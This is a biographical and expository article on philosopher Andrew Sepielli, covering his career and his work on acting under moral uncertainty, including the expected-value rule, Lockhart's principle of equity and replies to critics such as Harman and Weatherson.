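# Andrew Sepielli: Career and Philosophical Work

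## Education and academic career

Andrew Sepielli is a moral philosopher at the University of Toronto. In his early work he asked how a person should act when unsure what is right, and his doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University was one of the first book-length treatments of that question. Later, in his 2022 book *Pragmatist Quietism*, he argued that there are objective ethical truths that need no support from outside ethics. He also has a law degree and has written about the fairness of laws.

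### Basic terms

Most of this work falls within two branches of moral philosophy, normative ethics and metaethics. Normative ethics is the study of what makes actions right or wrong. Consequentialists hold that only outcomes count, while deontologists hold that some acts, such as breaking a promise, can be wrong even when they lead to a better outcome. Metaethics is the study of whether there are ethical truths, what they are and how anyone could know them. The University of Toronto's *300-Level Courses (2026-27)* lists a separate undergraduate course for each branch at Sepielli's campus.

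Suppose Nadia has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. On Friday night an elderly neighbour, recently widowed, asks her to spend the day with him. Nadia knows the situation thoroughly. The friend has other helpers and will manage, though he will be annoyed. The neighbour has nobody else and will be miserable alone. But she doesn't know whether she may break a promise just because breaking it would do more good, and no further facts about the situation will settle that.

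Nadia knows all the ordinary facts but is unsure what she has reason to do, or what is right. This is normative uncertainty, and because her question is a moral one, it is also moral uncertainty. Philosophers describe such states with credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1. Nadia might have a credence of 0.7 that the promise binds her and 0.3 that she should go wherever she would do the most good.

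The word "ought" has two senses, and ordinary ignorance of fact shows the difference best. Suppose Nadia's friend has cancelled the move, but the message has not reached Nadia. What she objectively ought to do depends on how things really are, so she ought to stay with her neighbour, since there is nothing to carry. What she subjectively ought to do depends on her own perspective, in which the move is still on, so if she were sure that promises bind, she ought to turn up at her friend's door.

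Sepielli extends the distinction from uncertainty about facts to uncertainty about morality. If the promise is binding, Nadia objectively ought to keep it, however confident she is. But there may also be something she ought to do in light of her doubts. Her credences alone may not determine what that is, because a mistake may be far more serious on one view than on the other. Some philosophers reject this extension altogether.

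Metaethics is relevant at a different point. If nothing makes it true or false that the promise binds Nadia, it is hard to see what she has a credence of 0.7 in.

### From engineering to philosophy

Sepielli told Richard Marshall in the interview *Pragmatist Quietism in Meta-Ethics* that as a child he disliked abstract puzzles and strategy games, read little, and has no memory of being curious about philosophical questions. He was interested in how parts work together in a system. He built and modified radio-controlled cars, took out their servomotors to make other devices, and later designed contraptions for science and engineering competitions. He entered college as a mechanical engineering major.

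He says that interest helped bring him to philosophy and has had a lasting influence on how he does it. He deliberately subtitled his book *A Meta-Ethical System*. He prefers to describe metaethicists as looking for the place of ethics within a wider picture of the world and how people make sense of it. The more usual description is a list of topics: the metaphysics of moral properties, the meaning of moral words, the psychology of moral judgment and the ways of gaining moral knowledge. Someone who works from that list can take up one problem at a time, but Sepielli wants the answers to fit together. He told Marshall that he finds clearing up mysteries more persuasive than rebutting individual objections.

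Sepielli's account also concerns his temperament, which he describes as extraordinarily sensitive for as long as he can remember. Cruelty that kind people seemed able to shrug off left him shaken, and as a teenager he was by turns furious and dejected when politicians supported harmful policies with facile arguments. When he found philosophy in college, it appealed to him partly as a way to expose such arguments. But thinking seriously about the possibility that people lack free will, or that there are no objective moral truths, left him for a long time in what he calls a "cold, grey netherworld", and he came to think that the only way out was more philosophy. He gave this account after writing a book on the objectivity of ethics, which may partly explain its neatness. Still, it explains why he resists treating metaethics as just a puzzle for specialists.

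According to his 2021 curriculum vitae, Sepielli graduated summa cum laude from Princeton in 2001 with an A.B. in philosophy. He went directly to Yale Law School, earned his J.D. in 2004, and began doctoral study at Rutgers the same year.

Rutgers University awarded Sepielli his doctorate in 2010, according to its list of past dissertations. His curriculum vitae and the University of Toronto philosophy department's page, *Andrew Sepielli*, give the same year. A University of Toronto research profile, also titled *Andrew Sepielli*, lists his time at Rutgers as 2004 to 2009, probably because he left for his first post in 2009 and Rutgers conferred the degree the following year.

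According to the same list, Ruth Chang chaired his dissertation, *'Along an Imperfectly-Lighted Path': Practical Rationality and Normative Uncertainty*. Chang is a philosopher of practical reason known for her work on hard choices, in which neither option seems better, yet the two do not seem equally good. Sepielli began working on normative uncertainty early in his graduate studies. In 2006 he reviewed Ted Lockhart's 2000 book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* for the journal *Ethics*. His first paper on the subject, "What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do", came out in 2009, before he had his degree.

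### Toronto

Sepielli joined the University of Toronto as an assistant professor in 2009 and became an associate professor with tenure in 2017. He is based at the Mississauga campus and also belongs to the graduate philosophy department on the St. George campus. The department's announcement, the University of Toronto's *2025 Faculty Promotions* (2025), dates his full professorship to 1 July 2025, though several pages, including the research profile and an earlier University of Toronto page, still give his old rank. The current department page lists him as Professor and Associate Chair of the Mississauga department, on sabbatical leave in the fall of 2026.

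Sepielli was a visiting professor at the Australian National University in spring 2016 and at Oxford in spring 2019. The University of Toronto reported that he received a 2023-24 Laurance S. Rockefeller Visiting Faculty Fellowship from Princeton's Center for Human Values, which brings scholars to Princeton to write about values in public and private life. He planned to work there on a second book, about method in normative ethics, and to consult Princeton's psychologists as well as its philosophers.

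Up to 2021 his curriculum vitae lists four grants and awards, worth $104,080 in all:

| Years | Grant or award | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2011-12 | Insight Grant, Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council of Canada | $11,480 |
| 2014-15 | New Researcher Award, Connaught Fund | $10,000 |
| 2017 | Research Excellence Award, University of Toronto | $2,000 |
| 2016-22 | Insight Grant, Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council of Canada | $80,600 |

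More than three quarters of the money came from the last of these. It ran while Sepielli's writing shifted towards metaethics, and it ended in the year *Pragmatist Quietism* appeared.

The list of papers in the same document shows that this shift was gradual. Of fifteen papers published or forthcoming by 2021, ten concern moral or normative uncertainty or the related subjective ought, and these date from 2009 to 2018. Three are on pragmatism or the objectivity of ethics, the earliest from 2016, so for a few years he was publishing on both subjects. Of the other two, one is on consequentialism and one is on law. In 2021 he listed his specialities as metaethics, normative ethics and pragmatism, and did not include uncertainty, though most of his papers were about it.

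His work with graduate students has a similar slant. The curriculum vitae names fifteen students on whose committees he served and one postdoctoral researcher, beginning in 2010. Pragmatism and metaethics is the subject given most often, for two of the students and the postdoctoral researcher, and two more students worked on neighbouring topics: normative concepts, and the philosophy of language together with metaethics. Two worked on the philosophy of action. The others ranged widely:

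- in ethics and politics: just war theory, animal ethics, the ethics of partiality (whether people may favour those close to them), practical reasoning, and social and political philosophy;
- in or partly in other fields: epistemology (with ethics in one case and cognitive science in another), the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of biology.

None of the sixteen entries lists moral uncertainty as its subject. Sepielli was a committee member for most of them. The document lists him as a supervisor for three, two in pragmatism and metaethics and one in just war theory.

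Less is recorded about his undergraduate teaching. The Mississauga list of third-year courses for 2026-27 does not name him as an instructor. This fits with his leave in the fall, but several winter courses had no instructor when the department drew up the list. His colleagues Sergio Tenenbaum and Fermin Fulda had the fall courses in normative ethics and metaethics.

### Work on law

Sepielli never held a post in a law school, but his legal training led to one substantial paper, "The Law's 'Majestic Equality'", published in the journal *Law and Philosophy* in 2013. The paper starts from an ironic line in Anatole France's novel *The Red Lily*, which says that the law, in its majestic equality, forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges, beg in the streets and steal bread.

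According to the abstract on his page in PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Sepielli finds two criticisms of laws such as the ban on sleeping under bridges. One is that they forbid things no law should forbid. On this view, a person with nowhere to go should be free to sleep under a bridge. The other is that they are much harder for some people to obey than for others. A rich man obeys the ban without noticing it, while a homeless man may have to walk the streets all night to obey it. Sepielli takes Anatole France to be making this second criticism.

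The two usually occur together, which makes it hard to tell whether the complaint about burdens has any force of its own. Sepielli therefore asks whether it can apply to a good law, one that forbids conduct that ought to be forbidden. He argues that it can, and that good laws distribute the burdens of compliance unfairly "surprisingly often". He accepts that speeding laws are not unfair just because people who love thrills find them harder to obey, but he doesn't think this shows that the burdens of good laws are always fair.

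If speeding laws are fair even though thrill-seekers find them harder to obey, then a law is not unfair merely because it is harder for some people to obey. Anyone who shares France's complaint therefore has to say what else makes a law unfair to the poor. Pointing out that the thrill-seeker's burden comes from a taste and the poor man's from deprivation may not be enough, because people do not always choose their tastes, and egalitarian philosophers have long disagreed about which disadvantages a person can fairly ask others to compensate for. The paper therefore belongs as much to the theory of distributive justice as to the philosophy of criminal law.

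France's third example is the theft of bread. Few people would abolish the law against theft, yet obeying it burdens a hungry person much more than a well-fed one. A law that forbids the wrong thing can be repealed, but when the law is a good one, a remedy has to address the burden while leaving the prohibition in place. A state might, for instance, feed the hungry or compensate the people whom the law burdens most. Sepielli ends the paper by showing how remedies for this kind of unfairness might work.

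In 2021 he had a second legal paper in progress, "Prosecutorial Wagering: A Solution to Some Problems with Plea Bargaining". In a plea bargain, a defendant pleads guilty in exchange for a lighter charge or sentence. A standard worry is that an innocent person who faces a long sentence after trial may find it prudent to accept the deal. As the title indicates, Sepielli's solution involves some kind of bet by the prosecutor. The topic is close to his work on choice under uncertainty, since neither side in a plea bargain can foresee the verdict. But the prosecutor and defendant are unsure what a court will decide, which is a matter of fact, whereas Nadia had all the facts and was unsure what was right.

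## The Rutgers dissertation: choosing when unsure what is right

Sepielli's dissertation, *'Along an Imperfectly-Lighted Path'*, is about how people in Nadia's position should choose. He first defends a rule for such choices and then tries to explain how anyone could have the information the rule requires. The explanation proved much harder, and he has changed it more than once.

### The most probable view

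Sepielli rejects the obvious advice to do whatever is most probably right, because it ignores how wrong an action would be if it were wrong. Few people accept the same advice when they are unsure about facts. In a 2018 handbook chapter, *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, he imagines a 1-in-1000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in twenty years. A device to deflect it would cost a million dollars, and engineers would have to start on it now. Obviously they should build it, even though there is a 99.9% chance that the money would be wasted. Sepielli asks whether the same reasoning applies when the doubt is about morality.

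Much everyday moral doubt is lopsided in this way. In his review *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, Brian Weatherson observes that people rarely have moral qualms about eating a tofu curry or writing a cheque to Oxfam, but may well have them about eating a steak, even if the arguments against eating meat have not fully convinced them.

In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of the rule Sepielli rejects. Their version, called My Favourite Theory, tells people to follow the moral theory in which they have most credence. Gustafsson later argued against it in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory*. He found that in some cases the rule leads a person through a sequence of choices that has less expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory in which the person has any credence.

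### The expected-value rule

Sepielli's alternative is to choose the action with the highest expected value. For an action A and moral hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, the formula is:

EV(A) = p(H₁) × v₁(A) + p(H₂) × v₂(A) + …

Here p(H₁) is the person's credence in the first hypothesis, and v₁(A) is the value of A if that hypothesis is true. In the paper that preceded the dissertation, *What to do when you don't know what to do* (2009), the hypotheses are "practical comparatives", claims that one action is better than another. A person can therefore use the rule without a complete moral theory.

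Suppose Nadia is choosing between a meat dish and a vegetable dish. She has a credence of 0.8 that the meat dish is better by 1 unit of value, because she would enjoy it slightly more. She has a credence of 0.2 that the vegetable dish is better by 10 units, because buying meat pays for serious cruelty. Multiplying each difference in value by its credence gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 in favour of the meat dish and 0.2 × 10 = 2 in favour of the vegetable dish. The vegetable dish therefore has the higher expected value, by 1.2, although the meat dish is four times as likely to be the better choice.

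With these credences, the vegetable dish is the better choice whenever the cruelty matters more than four times as much as the enjoyment. If Nadia had written 3 instead of 10, the meat dish would have been better. The choice therefore depends on the ratio between the stakes, and it is hard to see how she could determine it. One hypothesis concerns the stakes if animals hardly matter, and the other concerns the stakes if they matter a great deal, but neither seems to provide a way to compare the two. Sepielli compares this difficulty to an older one about well-being. Even if two people can each rank their own satisfactions, it is unclear what would make one person's gain larger than the other's loss.

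The asteroid case avoids the problem. People who disagree about other things all think losing a million dollars is much less bad than the end of humanity, so they can put both outcomes on roughly the same scale.

### A scale borrowed from other actions

In the 2009 paper, Sepielli tried to build a common scale from moral judgements the person does not doubt. The method has three steps, which Nadia can follow using some judgements about a lost wallet.

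She begins with a background ranking of actions. She is sure that returning the wallet today is a little better than returning it tomorrow, and that both are much better than keeping it. She also thinks the gap between returning it today and keeping it is ten times the gap between returning it today and returning it tomorrow. She can represent this by assigning 10 to returning it today, 9 to returning it tomorrow and 0 to keeping it.

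Next she needs conditionals that place the two dishes in the ranking. If the meat dish is better, choosing it is on a par with returning the wallet today, and choosing the vegetables is on a par with returning the wallet tomorrow. If the vegetable dish is better, choosing it is on a par with returning the wallet today, and choosing the meat is on a par with keeping the wallet.

| | If the meat dish is better (0.8) | If the vegetable dish is better (0.2) | Expected value |
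|---|---|---|---|
| Meat dish | 10 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Vegetable dish | 9 | 10 | 9.2 |

Finally, Nadia applies the formula. The vegetable dish again wins by 1.2, but the numbers now come from judgements she actually holds. The paper then extends the method to people with several hypotheses, conditionals or background rankings, including rankings that only partly agree about the sizes of the gaps.

The method works only if Nadia is surer about wallets than about meat, and sure enough about the gaps to say how large they are relative to each other. Most importantly, a day's delay in returning the wallet must matter exactly as much whether or not animals count. The method fails because it assumes this without justification.

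Toby Ord pointed out the flaw to Sepielli in 2008, and Brian Hedden later made the same point in print. Two theories can agree that one gap is ten times another without agreeing on how large either gap is. Treating agreement about proportions as agreement about size leads to a contradiction. Sepielli shows this with two theories that rank the same five actions, here called V, W, X, Y and Z. The numbers below are invented to fit his case.

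| | V to W | W to X | X to Y | Y to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps on theory M | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Gaps on theory N | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The gap from V to W equals the gap from W to X on both theories. V, W and X therefore form a shared ranking under the 2009 method, and the gap from V to W must be the same size on both theories. Multiplying everything on theory M by four makes these gaps equal. But X, Y and Z also form a shared ranking, since the gap from X to Y equals the gap from Y to Z on both theories. The gap from X to Y must therefore be the same size on both theories too, but after the multiplication it is 16 on theory M and 1 on theory N.

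Sepielli gave up the method in the dissertation because of this objection, and in the 2018 chapter he says it "will not work". He has also proposed that all moral views share a single scale of value, which would make an exchange rate unnecessary. That proposal needs an account of what the scale is and a reason to believe it exists.

In the 2018 chapter, Sepielli gives a different answer. He imagines a student who has never thought about factory farming and comes to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to human beings. She concludes that factory farming might be very bad. It would be odd if she concluded instead that cruelty to human beings might not be so bad. She holds the badness of cruelty to people fixed while her view of farming changes, so the two possibilities she is considering already share a scale. A philosopher could describe other pairs of theories that rank the same actions in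 the same order and have no such link, but the student isn't considering those.

This escapes the contradiction, because the comparison no longer has to follow from the rankings. It also covers fewer cases. Ron Aboodi, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who thanks Sepielli for his help, illustrates this limit with two diners in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (2022). One of them, Extani, doesn't know whether to eat fish because he can't decide between the moral theories of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. He took both theories from other people, and he knows nothing that would let him convert a unit of value in one into a unit in the other.

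The other diner, Inti, is torn between her own intuitions. If animal suffering is negligible beside human concerns, she rates eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, she rates eating the fish at −6 and avoiding it still at −1, since her frustration at missing the meal is equally bad either way. With a credence of 0.5 in each, avoiding the fish has an expected value of −1 and eating it −2.5. Aboodi thinks Inti's comparison can be justified because she built both hypotheses herself with one unit in mind. Sepielli's student resembles Inti. The 2018 chapter is less useful to someone who has just read two rival philosophers and so is likely to resemble Extani. Sepielli accepts that in many cases comparison may be impossible, or too rough to be useful.

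### Lockhart's principle of equity

In his 2000 book, Ted Lockhart proposed a solution that would also work for Extani, the "principle of equity among moral theories". In each choice, the person rescales the theories so that the best available action under each theory is equally right and the worst is equally wrong. Lockhart makes an exception for a theory on which all the available actions are equally right. He presents the principle as a way of treating the theories fairly.

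If Nadia follows Lockhart's principle, the gap between the two dishes is the same size whichever hypothesis is true, and the meat dish wins by 0.8 to 0.2. In any choice between just two actions, the principle makes the gap the same under every theory, so the choice depends only on the credences, and the advice is once again to do what is most probably right.

Sepielli (2006) reviewed Lockhart's book favourably but objected that the principle gives theories equal weight even when far more is at stake on one of them. He developed the criticism in a 2008 conference paper and published it as *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013). One of his objections is that the ranking of two actions depends on what else the person could do. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in theory T1, on which action A is worth 10 and action B is worth 0, and a credence of 0.4 in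 theory T2, on which A is worth 0 and B is worth 10. The ranges already match, and A has the higher expected value, 6 to 4. Then a third action, C, becomes available, worth −90 on T1 and 5 on T2. The values on T1 now run from −90 to 10, so the principle requires the person to rescale them to run from 0 to 10. This raises B's value on T1 from 0 to 9, and B now has the higher expected value, 9.4 to 6.

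| | T1, rescaled (0.6) | T2 (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 9.4 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |

B now ranks first by a wide margin. Adding C has reversed the order of A and B, even though C ranks last and nobody was going to choose it.

The same numbers illustrate Sepielli's charge of inconsistency. Before C was added, the gap between A and B was as large on T1 as on T2. Afterwards it is a tenth as large, although nothing about A, B or either theory has changed.

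Sepielli also objects that the principle can lead people into courses of action worse than others open to them. Suppose someone divides their credence equally among three theories, P, Q and R, and faces three choices, each between two actions. The table shows how much better or worse the action Lockhart's principle recommends is than the alternative, on each theory's own scale.

| | Theory P | Theory Q | Theory R |
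|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | +1 | +1 | −10 |
| Choice 2 | −10 | +1 | +1 |
| Choice 3 | +1 | −10 | +1 |
| Total | −8 | −8 | −8 |

In each choice, two of the three theories favour the recommended action, and rescaling hides how much worse the action is according to the third. If the values add up across choices, someone who follows the principle all three times does worse on every theory than someone who does the opposite each time. The example never compares value across theories, so someone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless cannot reject it for that reason.

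The objection that matters most for Sepielli's own project is that the principle is arbitrary. A person who follows it imposes a comparison between the theories' values whether or not they really compare that way, and what the person ought to do then depends partly on which method of rescaling they happened to pick. Sepielli thinks Lockhart's appeal to fairness doesn't help, because moral theories can't be treated fairly or unfairly. Giving utilitarianism less weight than another theory doesn't wrong it the way officials would wrong a voter by giving her ballot less weight than her neighbour's.

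In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord partly defend methods like Lockhart's. They keep the expected-value rule for theories whose values can be compared. For theories with measurable but incomparable values, they recommend "variance voting", which rescales the theories so that each one's values have the same spread. They offer this only as a principled way to decide when there is no true comparison to discover. The complaints about unequal stakes and inconsistent comparisons then lose their force, because the rescaled numbers are not meant to describe the theories.

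Another of Sepielli's objections concerns theories with no best or worst action. On some views about population, for example, adding another happy person always makes the world better, so Lockhart's principle has no top value to line up. Variance voting can often handle such theories, because a set of values with no upper limit can still have a definite spread.

*Moral Uncertainty* takes the dependence on other options more seriously. Its example concerns a related voting method for theories that only rank options. A manager has a credence of 0.3 in a view that ranks three job applicants A, B, C, another 0.3 in a view that ranks them B, C, A, and 0.4 in one that ranks them C, A, B. Under the Borda rule, which awards points by position, C wins. If A withdraws, B beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. *Moral Uncertainty* treats this as a real drawback that a reasonable person might find decisive. A person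 could avoid it by rescaling over every conceivable action instead of the available ones, but would then need to know where each available action falls among all possible actions, which nobody knows. Sepielli had already criticized a version of Lockhart's principle that uses all conceivable situations.

The fallback is still open to the objection about sequences of choices. In the three-choice example above, variance voting and the Borda rule give the same recommendations as Lockhart's principle, and so lead to the same loss according to every theory. Gustafsson argues that his own objection to My Favourite Theory also applies to both methods, and to others that avoid comparing value across theories. Avoiding these comparisons therefore has its own drawback, which is some reason to keep looking for a way to make them.

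### Earlier and later work

Sepielli credits late medieval and early modern Catholic theologians with formulating the first rules for acting under moral doubt. One of them, Bartolomeo de Medina, held that an action is not formally sinful if there is a reasonable probability that it is permissible. More recently, Lockhart's book on the subject came out ten years before the dissertation.

Jacob Ross, who like Sepielli has a Rutgers doctorate, published "Rejecting Ethical Deflationism" in 2006. Ross looked for common ground between moral views in the values behind their rankings, such as human pleasure, equality and justice. Sepielli calls this better than his own 2009 proposal but thinks it faces the same kind of objection. Two theories might agree on the values and their proportions, but the sizes of those values might still not be comparable between the theories.

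The expected-value rule has since become a standard position, though not everyone is satisfied with the arguments for it. Sepielli defended it in the first part of his dissertation, but a later paper, *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, says that this default view has had little positive argument in its favour, and then offers some. Christian Tarsney's dissertation, *Rationality and Moral Risk*, defends the more modest claim that rationality sometimes requires people to hedge against the possibility that their moral views are wrong. Like Sepielli, Tarsney has to answer the worry that any comparison of value across theories is arbitrary. Some critics reject the whole approach because they think moral probabilities are irrelevant to what a person ought to do.

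### What a person must do

The expected-value rule ranks a person's options but does not determine which one the person must take. The dissertation treats this as a separate question, along with what to do when unsure of the rule itself.

The difference matters because many people believe that some acts are supererogatory, meaning that they do more good than duty requires. Suppose Lena is thinking of giving a quarter of her salary to famine relief. She is sure that giving would be better than keeping the money, and equally sure that it is optional. If she must always choose the action with the highest expected value, she must give. In his review of Lockhart's book, Sepielli had already asked how such a framework could represent theories that allow for supererogation.

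Uncertainty makes the demand harder to avoid, because under the rule even a small credence in a very demanding morality can determine much of how a person should live. Suppose instead that Lena is 90% confident that she has slightly more reason to keep the money, because her own projects matter too, and 10% confident that keeping it would be a grave wrong. If the wrong is more than nine times as large as the advantage of keeping the money, the rule again favours giving.

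Horton and Ross (the same Jacob Ross) raise both complaints against the dominant views in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference* (2025). They add that those views cannot handle indeterminate theories, on which one good may have no exact weight against another, leaving no definite number to put into the formula.

On their own view, an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to some set of preferences that the person may permissibly have. Lena may be permitted either to care somewhat more about her own projects than about strangers or to care about everyone equally. If keeping the money is best relative to the partial preferences and giving it is best relative to the impartial ones, she may do either. Her doubts would still count, because if she became confident enough that keeping the money was gravely wrong, giving might be best relative to every set of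 preferences she may permissibly have, and then she would have to give.

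## Replies to critics of acting on moral probabilities

Horton and Ross reject the expected-value rule, but they agree with Sepielli that Lena's moral doubts affect what she ought to do. Sepielli has said that he used to find this view too obvious to defend, but between 2014 and 2016 the philosophers Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden each argued that it is false. Adapting a name of Harman's, Sepielli uses "moral uncertaintism" for the view that, in an important sense, what one ought to do depends on the probabilities of moral claims. His replies rest on an account of the subjective ought that he published in 2012.

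### The best try

In *Subjective Normativity and Action Guidance* (2012), Sepielli defines what a person subjectively ought to do as that person's best try at doing what is objectively valuable. He uses "value" to mean the strength of the reasons for an action, so the definition doesn't presuppose consequentialism.

Sepielli writes "valuable" rather than "best" because the action most likely to be best is not always the sensible choice. Suppose action A has a 0.51 chance of being worth 100 and a 0.49 chance of being worth −1,000,000, while action B is certain to be worth 99. A is more likely to be the best action, but a sensible person would choose B. Sepielli also leaves the expected-value rule out of the definition. He thinks the rule is correct, but more cautious people disagree with him about which try is best, and a definition shouldn't settle that dispute.

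People need the concept of trying only when they are consciously in doubt. Nobody has to try to say their mother's name. Sepielli can simply play an A7 chord on a guitar, but on a banjo he has to try. He wouldn't bet his life on what the guitar's strings are, but he has no conscious doubt about them while he plays.

Suppose a millionaire offers to give $1,000 to a charity of Sepielli's choice. If Sepielli is sure that he has most reason to choose Oxfam, he names Oxfam. But he might be torn between two views of his reasons, one ranking Oxfam first, Greenpeace second and PlanUSA third, and the other reversing the order. To make a choice that makes sense to him, he must also ask which charity to choose given that either view may be right, and an answer to that question is a subjective norm.

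Sepielli rejects other philosophers' explanation that such norms are needed because people can be guided only by what is in their own minds. A person who is certain but mistaken is just as cut off from the facts as a person in doubt, yet she has no trouble acting. He attributes the doubter's trouble to "a divided mind". He also denies that the feeling of doubt is merely a warning signal. Suppose a student knows an exam answer but feels that she has misremembered it. If she learns that a drug is causing the feeling, she can ignore it and write the answer down. If she has no idea what the answer is, learning about the drug won't help.

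The account also needs a distinction between expressing a belief and reporting it. Someone who believes that her plane leaves at four reasons from the thought "the plane leaves at four", which expresses her belief, rather than from "I believe the plane leaves at four", which reports it. If she is less sure, she thinks "the plane will probably leave at four, so I should be there by three". Here "probably" expresses her credence without mentioning it. Sepielli calls this kind of probability "epistemic probability", though in 2012 he used the term "minimal probability". The distinction matters because a speaker can report that Tom has a credence of 0.2 in rain while thinking that there is no chance of rain.

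### False moral views

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, assumes that people are blameworthy only if they act as they subjectively ought not to. For example, Anne is blameless when she gives her dying husband poison that she has every reason to think is a cure, because she did what she subjectively ought to have done. Harman argues that if moral credences also determined the subjective ought, a Mafia family member who was certain that loyalty required him to kill innocent people would be blameless too. But she thinks that his knowing he is killing innocent people is enough to make him blameworthy.

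Harman's alternative is actualism, the view that what a person subjectively ought to do usually depends on her beliefs about non-moral facts and on whichever moral view is actually true.

Two of Harman's cases show the difference. Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise at the shooting range, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She obviously shouldn't shoot. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to some conservative speeches, he is 90% sure that he ought to teach her, but thinks there is a 10% chance that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. Unlike Barbara, he knows what he would be doing. If the wrong is grave enough, moral uncertaintism seems to imply that he should refuse. Harman thinks he should teach her, and that Sue could reasonably resent a refusal.

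In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* (2017), Sepielli replies that subjective rightness depends on the epistemic probabilities of moral claims, not on the father's credences. He puts the probability that women have a "proper role" of this kind at about zero, because he thinks morality concerns such things as pleasure, pain and autonomy. On this view, Bob ought to teach Sue. Sepielli suggests more tentatively that a false theory may excuse someone from blame if the things it values have a good chance of being valuable. He contrasts the father, whose failure is one of character, with someone who accepts a subtly inconsistent theory about pleasure and autonomy through a lack of cleverness.

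This gives the right verdict on Bob and avoids an objection Harman had already made to a similar reply. She considered a version of the view in which only justified moral credences count, and objected that what the people around a gangster say might justify his beliefs. But an epistemic probability expresses the speaker's credence, regardless of what the gangster is justified in believing.

A drawback of this reply is that moral uncertaintism was supposed to guide people in doubt, yet Bob, reasoning just as Sepielli describes, will think there is a 10% chance of a grave wrong and refuse. Sepielli can say that Bob has the probability wrong, but this is close to Harman's complaint that Bob has morality wrong. Anyone who shared Bob's doubts would also have to agree that he should refuse. Sepielli's and Harman's positions differ most when the person judging is also unsure, as many people are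 about eating meat.

Harman also anticipates that her opponents might retreat to a claim about what a person ought to do considering only her moral credences. She compares this to the case of Nora, who knows that Tom says the earth is only 6,000 years old and that scientists agree it is older. Harman grants that Nora ought to believe Tom, considering only what he says, but she finds this truth uninteresting.

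Sepielli agrees about Nora and adds that, considering only the reasons in favour, she ought to accept a dare to get a tattoo of the monster Cthulhu. But he thinks relying on moral probabilities is not arbitrary in this way, because an uncertain person needs them to identify her best try. Telling Nadia to follow whichever moral view is true doesn't help her decide what to do. Sepielli suspects that his critics, when seriously torn, also weigh the chance that each view is right.

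He is probably right about that, though what people do when torn doesn't prove that there is an ought they are trying to follow. Harman can also explain some of the cases that make moral caution attractive. Her slaveholder Bernard is 90% sure that he must beat his slaves and 10% sure that doing so is gravely wrong. She says he should stop because he knows that he is beating captive people, and that his doubts are irrelevant. Her explanation is convincing because everyone now knows that beating slaves is wrong, but it helps less with moral questions that remain open.

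Actualism also has to separate moral beliefs from factual ones, which isn't always possible. Suppose a guest trusts her host never to serve food that is wrong to eat. Whether she thinks the stew contains meat may then depend on whether she thinks eating meat is permissible. In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski (2019) argues that existing views on both sides go wrong when factual beliefs depend on moral ones. He proposes a solution that only people who think normative uncertainty matters can use.

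### Caring about rightness as such

In his 2014 paper "Running Risks Morally", Weatherson raises an objection about motives. His example is Martha, who thinks that eating meat is probably permissible but may be seriously wrong. Weatherson holds that she does wrong by eating a steak only if eating meat really is wrong. If she turned it down, he argues, she would have to be acting out of concern for morality as such, not for the cow's sake, because she doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner. He draws on Michael Smith, who wrote in *The Moral Problem* that good people care about things like honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends. Smith called it a fetish to care only about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be.

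Hedden makes a narrower charge in *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016). He sees nothing wrong with thinking harder about a moral question, but thinks it is fetishistic to want a rule for hedging under moral uncertainty. He also doubts that anyone needs such a rule, because people may in principle be able to discover the basic moral truths by reflection alone, whereas they cannot discover the contents of an unlabelled pill bottle that way.

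In *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* (2016), Sepielli replies that Martha can be moved by the cow's interests, to a degree that reflects her credence that they matter. People often act on partial belief, as when someone drives to a grocery store that may be closed. If a friend asked Martha why she refused the steak, she would probably mention the risk of doing wrong, but perhaps only because citing the cow's interests would make her sound more confident than she is. Smith himself holds that a moral judgement moves a rational person according to both its importance and her confidence in it, and doesn't think acting on an uncertain judgement is any more fetishistic than acting on a certain one.

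Sepielli doesn't think it would be so bad even if Martha were moved by rightness as such. Smith was criticising people who have no other ultimate motive. Martha can care directly about friends and animals when she is sure what matters, and fall back on a concern for rightness when she isn't. If she ignored her doubts instead, she would be acting recklessly by her own standards, and her motive would not be much better. Sepielli also denies that bad motives would make the norm false. They may reduce the credit a person deserves, but it would be odd to reject an otherwise advisable action because one would do it for a bad reason.

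The point about the cow damages Weatherson's case most, since it draws on Smith's own account of motivation. It is less convincing when someone has to weigh one moral view against another, because she is then asking how much is at stake morally, and that does sound like a concern with morality itself. But Weatherson would still have to show that a norm is false because the motive for following it is bad, and Sepielli gives good reasons to doubt that he can.

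Aboodi (2016), in *One Thought Too Few*, defends the motive. He argues that people who lack it are badly placed to respond well when they are rightly unsure of their basic values and resolving the doubt matters a great deal. Weatherson maintains his position in his 2019 book *Normative Externalism*, where he argues that what matters is living up to the correct principles, whether or not they are one's own.

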